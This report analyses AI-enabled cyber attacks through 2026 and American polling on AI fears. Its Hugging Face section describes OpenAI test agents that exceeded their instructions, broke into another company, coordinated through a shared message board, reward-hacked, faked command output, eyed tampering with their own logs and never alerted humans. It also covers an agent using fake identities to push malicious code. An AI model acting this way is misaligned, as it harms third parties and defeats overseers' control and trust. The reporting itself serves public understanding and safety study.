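### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world and succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

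Anthropic runs Claude, so it could observe what the attackers asked for and what Claude did, but it had to infer who they were and which government they worked for. The record of Claude's work also needed checking, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret. The victims could confirm what the attackers accessed, and governments might be able to confirm who sent them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that other companies could have used to look for the same attackers.

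Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* interprets the disclosure as confirmation that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools can do much of an advanced intrusion team's work. That may be right, but the 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the labour, not a measure of how much it added to the attackers' capabilities. A state-backed team could presumably have done the same work by hand, more slowly or with more people. How worrying Anthropic's evidence is depends on how many extra targets the spies could reach by using Claude, and the evidence doesn't include that number.

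### Google's report of November 2026

Google also monitors how attackers use AI, and its conclusions have changed as models have improved. In January 2025 it reported that chatbots helped hackers work faster but were unlikely to give them breakthrough capabilities, according to *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says* (2025), a Voice of America article that КУПУЙ! republished. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described gains in productivity. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

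The May report also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw before the software's maker has a fix. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" this, according to the company's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

On 16 November 2026 Google announced what it considers the first fully automated cyber attack. Its researchers had found an internet-exposed server running a group of AI agents. The agents studied widely used software, worked out where it was vulnerable and attacked without waiting for a person's approval. They used commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines.

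The server also held data from victims, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. In *Google* (2026), the Romanian news site Realitatea.net describes some of this data as stolen. The evidence therefore points to actual attacks, not only to a program that could be used for them.

Other parts of Google's account are inferences. The researchers concluded that the operator spoke Russian because the files contained Russian comments and documentation. This doesn't show that the operator was in Russia or worked for its government, and Google named neither a group nor a state, as the Bulgarian article *Безпрецедентно* notes. One comment was an instruction on where to enter the keys that give access to AI models, so a person had to set the system up, even if nobody directed the attack once it began.

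The claim that no human took part in the attack itself is harder to check from outside. Someone may have helped the program even though it was designed to run without help, and only detailed logs could show whether that happened. The owners of the French websites could compare Google's account with their own records, and the companies that supplied the commercial models could look for the operator's requests.

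Whether this was the first fully automated cyberattack, as Google claims, depends on the definition. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being told to. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) distinguishes the two because the July attack does not seem to have been a deliberate crime against chosen targets.

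Google has a commercial interest in warning about AI attacks. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google said humans could not defend against autonomous attacks at human speed, and that it promoted its own AI defence product. But Google had played down AI hacking in January 2025, so its later warning is more credible than one from a source that had always been alarmed.

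Writers brought film villains into their coverage of the operation, though it involved none. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* begins with a film hacker in a basement, surrounded by green code, and ends with the Marvel villain Ultron.

### Known damage

Nobody seems to have published a total for the damage from AI-assisted hacking. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them and considered 80 nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These figures cover attacks of every kind and end just before the NCSC noticed a marked rise in attacks that used AI agents.

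That rise began in September 2026. Organisations in several sectors reported attacks, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says that some took services offline or left intruders with access they could use later. The NCSC found that the agents had exploited familiar weaknesses and had given attackers no capability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks differed from ordinary ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

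This partly supports a sceptical view of AI hacking. In January 2025 Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that AI had sped up some things but had not dramatically changed the game. In April 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that models were "not finding new attacks" (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*). He did not yet consider AI a threat to national security.

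Segal was describing much weaker models, so his remark is now useful mainly as a historical record. In November, Horne still held that AI had not created new ways to attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, but he also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Both can be true, because AI can make existing kinds of attack more frequent.

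The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows that it can be hard to establish even whether AI was involved. The DWP, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected the attack on 26 November 2026 and took a range of services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that payments continued and that the department had no evidence that intruders had obtained personal details.

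Four days after the attack, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Speed is a clue, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. The government had not identified the tools or the attackers and was still investigating. Even so, Engadget soon described the incident as "an AI-powered hack", and The Straits Times listed it among recent AI-assisted attacks. This is a small case of what Kasperson and colleagues call social amplification, because the outlets reported an inference as fact.

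SlashGear also infers too much from its figures. Under a heading about the growing number of AI attacks, it reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier. These figures count all exploited zero-day flaws, whether or not attackers used AI, and one month can be unusual.

Hacking can also cause physical damage without AI. British meat suppliers said their fridges heated up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. The Korea Times does not attribute those attacks to AI. If AI makes such attacks easier, people may lose their food without any robot being involved, and they would probably never learn whether an AI model helped.

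### Evidence that AI helps defenders

Two British government pilot projects have used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 security flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This is a real gain, because attackers can no longer use those flaws. But ITPro does not report how serious the flaws were, or how many the government would have found without AI. The figure is therefore no better a measure of how much AI helps defenders than Zero Energy is of how much it helps attackers.

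AISI and the NCSC see other uses. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems before an attack and detecting intruders. AISI has also had frontier models check its own research platform for configuration errors. A similar check before the Zero Energy test began might have found the router error that AISI's reviewers missed.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In the Voice of America article, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security said the default assumption should be that AI will help both about equally, since both need to find the same flaws. Segal suspected that AI would not solve the problem of defence, because defence had always been hard and earlier technology had not solved it.

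Withers's argument is strongest for a company that can repair its own software quickly, and works less well for a hospital that depends on a supplier's old machine. The hospital can use a model to find the flaw, but the supplier may have stopped issuing fixes years ago, and the hospital still needs the machine.

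## AI agents that broke into companies, and the word "rogue"

The spies who used Claude in 2025 picked their victims, and the server that Google found in 2026 had been set up by someone to carry out attacks. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without anyone directing them to. OpenAI did not realise until a week after the attack ended.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the break-in. It had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED reports that the company thought the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. Before OpenAI's announcement, readers would naturally have pictured a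 criminal or a spy.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, to find out what safeguards they would need. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

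Some of the tasks were impossible, though their creators had not intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. An agent with an impossible task can give up or look for another way to pass, and these agents rarely gave up. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in software that the agents shared, and others found it and replied. Of the tasks that came up in their messages, 93% were among the 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

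OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the messages and the agents' records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

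Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They didn't because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. So they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack.

The agents had cheated to get the flag, and they carried out the attack to find out whether the test checked for cheating. OpenAI's version did not, so they would have passed by submitting the flag, and the attack did not improve their scores.

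### What the agents were after

Models of this kind write out working notes before they act. When researchers say that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something, they are mostly summarising those notes.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to sort the reasons in the notes of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The reasons included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it for 97 agents, finding solutions or records of other attempts for 89, and helping other agents for 21. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

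OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. That fits the account by Wijk and colleagues better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. However, Wijk and colleagues did not check the sorting by motive closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

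The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

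The agents' instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their notes that attacking another company was out of scope. One explained in its notes why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because that would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack joined in.

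Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. One noted that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% faked the output of a command. The fakes were small, obvious experiments meant for the automated scorer, and the researchers found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

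These findings depend heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. The company chose the dates that the investigation covered, removed some details before publication and did not let the researchers run the main model. The researchers spent six days at its offices with so many records that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

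### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed this and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using shared software as a message board. OpenAI's technical report records that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

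A week later the agents' activity crashed the software. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the first board was.

Training probably contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a security hole, copied the original and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to do the same again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

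OpenAI also ran tests with its ordinary product settings, meaning the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. These reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how ChatGPT behaves for customers, but better evidence of what can happen inside an AI company, where staff test stronger models with fewer restrictions.

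### Other incidents

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models. The break-ins happened during tests that were set up wrongly, the earliest in April. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

In August 2026 AISI, the British institute that built Zero Energy, reported that some agents in its own tests had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused.

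That agent combined hacking with manipulation, two dangers that the familiar images show separately. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### Neither uplift nor a film plot

None of this counts as uplift, because the agents were not helping anyone who wanted to break into Hugging Face. Screening customers for criminals, a common defence against misuse, would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI.

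The attack also differs from the usual film plot. The agents' notes express excitement, frustration and concern for other agents, but the investigators report no hatred of people. Of the famous film machines, HAL comes closest because it puts its mission above everything else. But HAL resists being shut down, whereas some of these agents gathered information for the others by volunteering for experiments that could end their own runs, and at least one of those runs ended permanently.

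The July 2026 attack involved both hacking and loss of control, because the agents used hacking to get past the limits that OpenAI had set. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Before that summer, people could easily treat the two as separate worries, since hacking meant criminals with better tools and loss of control sounded more like science fiction. But the skills that AISI measures on its cyber ranges, which would be useful to a thief, are also the ones an agent needs to get out of a test.

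Whether OpenAI fully lost control is debatable. The agents acted against its intentions, but it could stop them once it understood what was happening, and it began to do so on 19 July. Its main failure was noticing so late. In a later episode, on 20 September, it noticed within minutes that an agent had got out of its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours, according to a lawsuit by the state of California.

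### California's lawsuit

State officials pressed OpenAI within weeks of the attack. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general contends that the company failed to test its technology responsibly. OpenAI had kept the main model in the attack for internal use, but the announcement describes it as one the company had "released".

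California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

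Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of them. A reader could easily mistake the incidents for 80 successful attacks.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though the court could count violations quite differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models. The order to change testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

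OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims at the time of these reports.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

Bonta objected in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the way people had told the story "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He said the attack was the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. News outlets still used the word "rogue". AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the agents "went rogue". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) uses the word in its headline and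 quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Ahmed had made a similar complaint in August. He thinks words like "rogue" and "escape" suit AI companies, because people who believe agents act on their own will hold the companies less responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, complains of "accountability laundering", in which designers, deployers and customers blame one another.

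Others think part of the problem lay in the models themselves. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. OpenAI speaks of "dangerous actions that no human directed", though it benefits if people blame the agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.

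Seth's remark was about Anthropic and does not fit the Hugging Face case. Nobody told those agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to one weakness in one piece of software, and their own notes show that many of them recognised the limit and went past it. A description that leaves this out makes it sound as if the agents were only following instructions.

But the critics are right about how much people contributed, and readers who are told only that some agents went rogue don't learn about it. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, removed the filters, let tens of thousands of agents share the same software, rewarded earlier versions for cheating and did not stop the run in June.

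"Rogue" also misleadingly suggests that the agents were exceptions, like an elephant that has left its herd, though neither side mentions this. Over 90% of the agents that could have joined the attack did so. This behaviour was normal for that model in those conditions, which is more worrying than a few bad agents would be, but also easier to study and correct.

Admitting that the agents disobeyed does not excuse OpenAI. A dog's owner may have to pay if the dog slips its lead and bites the postman, even though the owner did not want that to happen. California relies on the misbehaviour in its complaint, accusing OpenAI of developing models that "fail to follow instructions" and "cheat on tasks".

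*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers the term "agentic tool" for something between a passive tool and a humanlike mind. An agentic tool can pursue goals with some autonomy, but people still determine its objectives and the conditions it works in. The term describes the Hugging Face agents fairly well, since nearly everything they did began with a test that OpenAI set. It fits less well where agents took up goals from one another and did work that could not help their own scores.

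The term is unlikely to catch on in headlines. "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, against their instructions" is longer than "AI goes rogue", but it names the company and makes the disobedience clear.

### An experiment on human-like language

Ahmed's argument assumes that describing AI in human terms affects whom people blame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found little or no immediate effect.

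The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed 815 responses. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading randomly assigned extracts from three published articles. Some extracts were about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. For each technology, they wrote one version in human-like terms and one without them. For example, one version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other says that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

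A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI, as a test of whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

The questions covered five subjects:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm: the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI system itself
- whether people could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers
- how well safety testing works
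- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading.

Human-like language in the text made no substantial difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. A Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas a non-significant result on a standard test shows only that no effect was detected.

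The warning substantially changed people's views and led them to describe the chatbot in more human terms. Alarm may therefore encourage people to describe AI in human terms, and some of the talk of rogue agents may result from fear rather than cause it. The experiment can't establish this, because the warning articles differed from the others in content as well as tone.

In the 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, an alarming sentence barely changed support for AI. The warning here may have had a larger effect because people read several pages of it, but the two experiments also used different questions.

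The design has a small weakness because Hou and colleagues assigned the texts before excluding people who did badly on a reading test. They excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the plainer text about language models and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version, so the remaining readers may differ slightly between the groups.

The experiment also leaves the dispute over "rogue" largely open. Its four main texts neutrally explained how a technology works, and none was a news report about agents attacking a company. "Rogue" also implies wrongdoing, which "think" does not. Participants read for a single session, while the public sees such words for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have an effect they did not measure. They finished collecting responses in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

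## What people say they fear in opinion polls

In a national poll of 2,545 adults by ABC, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos, more Americans saw a high risk of hacking than of any other AI danger (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The poll ran from 9 to 13 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

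| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Respondents rated each risk separately and did not rank hacking against unemployment. Majorities in every party and age group called hacking a high risk. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of greater inequality (66% to 36%) and of extinction (40% to 24%).

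The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's report, adds that several questions went to only half the sample, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Hacking's eight-point lead is probably still real, but the order of jobs and decisions could be due to chance.

### Who people think will do the hacking

The phrase "AI hacking secure computer systems" leaves out the attacker. People who answer "high risk" may be thinking of a gang using a chatbot, a foreign intelligence service, or AI agents that break out of a test on their own.

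In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September, 52% of Americans surveyed said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% said neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

People who worry about both had to pick one, so the share of Americans who worry about autonomous agents could be higher than a third. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so at least 40% had that concern but did not pick autonomous agents as the greater worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

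Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI for harm. More Americans do have this worry, but the question did not measure how strongly they felt it. The question was also about harm to humanity, so it does not show how many of those who fear AI hacking are thinking of a human hacker.

Other pollsters name the attacker in the question. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Naming foreign governments and asking about a period as long as 20 years may have raised these figures. Respondents may also have been thinking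 of attacks other than cyber attacks.

### Why the figures for extinction differ so much

The October poll found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction. A few weeks earlier, 73% had told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Most of this gap is probably because the polls asked different questions.

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could reasonably say they are very concerned, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. They could also say that a 1 in 20 risk is not high. They would then count towards the 73% but not the 33%, without contradicting themselves. Quinnipiac's wording was also easier to agree with, because it asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and something can threaten human survival without ending it.

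Pollsters also have to decide which answers to add together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A headline could accurately give 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it combined. The conservative Blaze Media and the liberal Talking Points Memo, in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, both led with the broadest count.

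| Question | Broadest count | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could potentially threaten human survival? (September 2026) | 73% | 38% very concerned |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? (September 2026) | 63% | 37% significant or almost certain |
| How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? (October 2026) | – | 33% high |

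The questions are paraphrased. If we count only the stronger answers, the three polls nearly agree. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because being very concerned about something is not the same as thinking it probable. The 33% may also combine two answers, because iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that draws on the *Washington Post*, describes people in the same poll as seeing a "high or very high" risk of job losses.

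In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups differed less on how likely they thought it was.

Answers to questions about likelihood can also be hard to interpret. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo that October. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". But 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24% must have called both of the last two likely, though they are hard to reconcile. Some people presumably say "somewhat likely" when they mean "possible".

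### Whether fear of AI hacking has grown

No earlier poll seems to have included a question worded comparably to the October one, so polling cannot show whether the break-ins of 2026 made people more afraid of AI hacking. The nearest questions come from three older polls. The Star's *Poll* (2021) covers one on hacking in general, by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the Pearson Institute. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, published one in 2023, and Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* gives results from the summer of 2025.

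| Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hacking, with no mention of AI | About 90% at least somewhat concerned, about two-thirds very or extremely |
| 2023 | AI being used for cyber attacks | 80% worried |
| July–August 2025 | Cyber attacks with AI | 85% at least somewhat concerned, 58% very or extremely |
| October 2026 | AI hacking secure systems | 73% see a high risk |

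The questions in the last two rows measure different things, so the rows don't show a trend. If they did, fear of AI hacking would have fallen by 12 points in the year when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to believe.

The table shows that people feared hacking before 2026, and before most of them had used a chatbot. This complicates the prediction that people will underrate an intrusion because they cannot picture it. Few people can picture what an AI agent does inside a network, but many have had a password stolen or received a letter about a data breach, so examples of hacking come to mind easily. They may be applying a familiar fear to AI rather than responding to anything they know about it.

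Polls from early 2026 suggest that related worries were also common before the attack. *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% of adults held this view in February, while only 3% expected their information to become more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

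Polls can only rank the dangers that pollsters ask about. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults. The most common concern was political chaos, followed by the fear that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (71%). The other subjects Davis lists include military use, electricity consumption and the replacement of personal relationships, but not hacking.

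Questions that pollsters repeat give better evidence of change. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Polls had found similar levels of fear two years earlier. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) reported a figure of 46%, and in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) a majority thought that AI could threaten civilisation.

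Americans' answers to two repeated poll questions about AI in general changed little over the summer of 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. A three-point rise in a sample of that size could easily be chance.

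YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

Even a clear rise that autumn would be hard to attribute to the break-ins. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news.

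### What people say without a list

People mention hacking much less often when they have to think of the risks themselves. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans to explain the risks of AI in their own words. In a summary of such answers by New Space Economy (2025), 17% of those who rated the risks as high mentioned losing control of the technology, 11% mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and 9% mentioned job losses. The last two figures are far below the 73% for hacking and 65% for jobs in October 2026. Some of the gap may reflect the year between the polls, but most of it is probably due to the format, since people may agree with dangers on a pollster's list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

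Still, people did mention criminals without being prompted. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation.

Some people also mention films when they talk about their fears of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC and includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota. He worries most about losing his job, and he can imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then mentions *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says that people relate to it.

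Theusch uses the film much as the Hungarian students did, as a reference that everyone will understand. It does not seem to have replaced his practical fear, and he describes the trucks at least as vividly as the robots. One driver can't show how common this is, but other Americans care about both subjects. In the poll, about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce.

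### Trust in the companies, and what people want done

Much of the public evidence about AI hacking comes from AI companies, whose leaders few Americans trust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had not so much. Only 3% had a lot. Similarly, 73% of people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. (That is the third unrelated 73% from the same few weeks, and they are easy to mix up.)

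Distrust could make people dismiss a company's warning as advertising, or think that the truth must be worse than the company admits. The polls do not distinguish between these reactions.

Trust in politicians is also low. The Pulse of NH reports that in an October poll, 49% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Two-thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

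Support for regulation is broad, but the level of support depends on the options pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. Some of the people who chose a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

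The way a question introduces a policy may also affect people's answers. In 2023, pollsters asked about a six-month pause after telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. This wording gives people a reason to say yes before they have thought about the policy, and some may defer to the leaders. YouGov then tested three ways of asking about the pause.

### How AI ranks among other problems

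Large majorities fear some effects of AI, but very few voters in two 2026 polls ranked it among the country's biggest issues. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the United States from a list of 16. 1% put AI first and 3% put it in their top two, compared with 46% for the cost of living. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked the same question, and 1% again put AI first, while 4% put it in their top two.

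These figures probably understate how much AI matters to voters. The list had no entry for hacking, so someone worried about an attack on the power grid might have chosen national security. Someone who expected to lose her job to AI might have chosen jobs and the economy. Both polls also came before the attack on Hugging Face.

By October, data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and ABC News found that 66% of Americans opposed building more of them. Voters can feel strongly about a nearby data centre without thinking about hacking, so a rise in AI's ranking would not show that they had made cyber attacks a priority.

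Pollsters learn more about what is on people's minds when they don't offer a list of answers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters (10%) but far fewer than named climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) or pandemics (37%). The American polls that asked directly about extinction from AI found much more concern, which suggests that many people who say they are concerned would not have raised the subject themselves.

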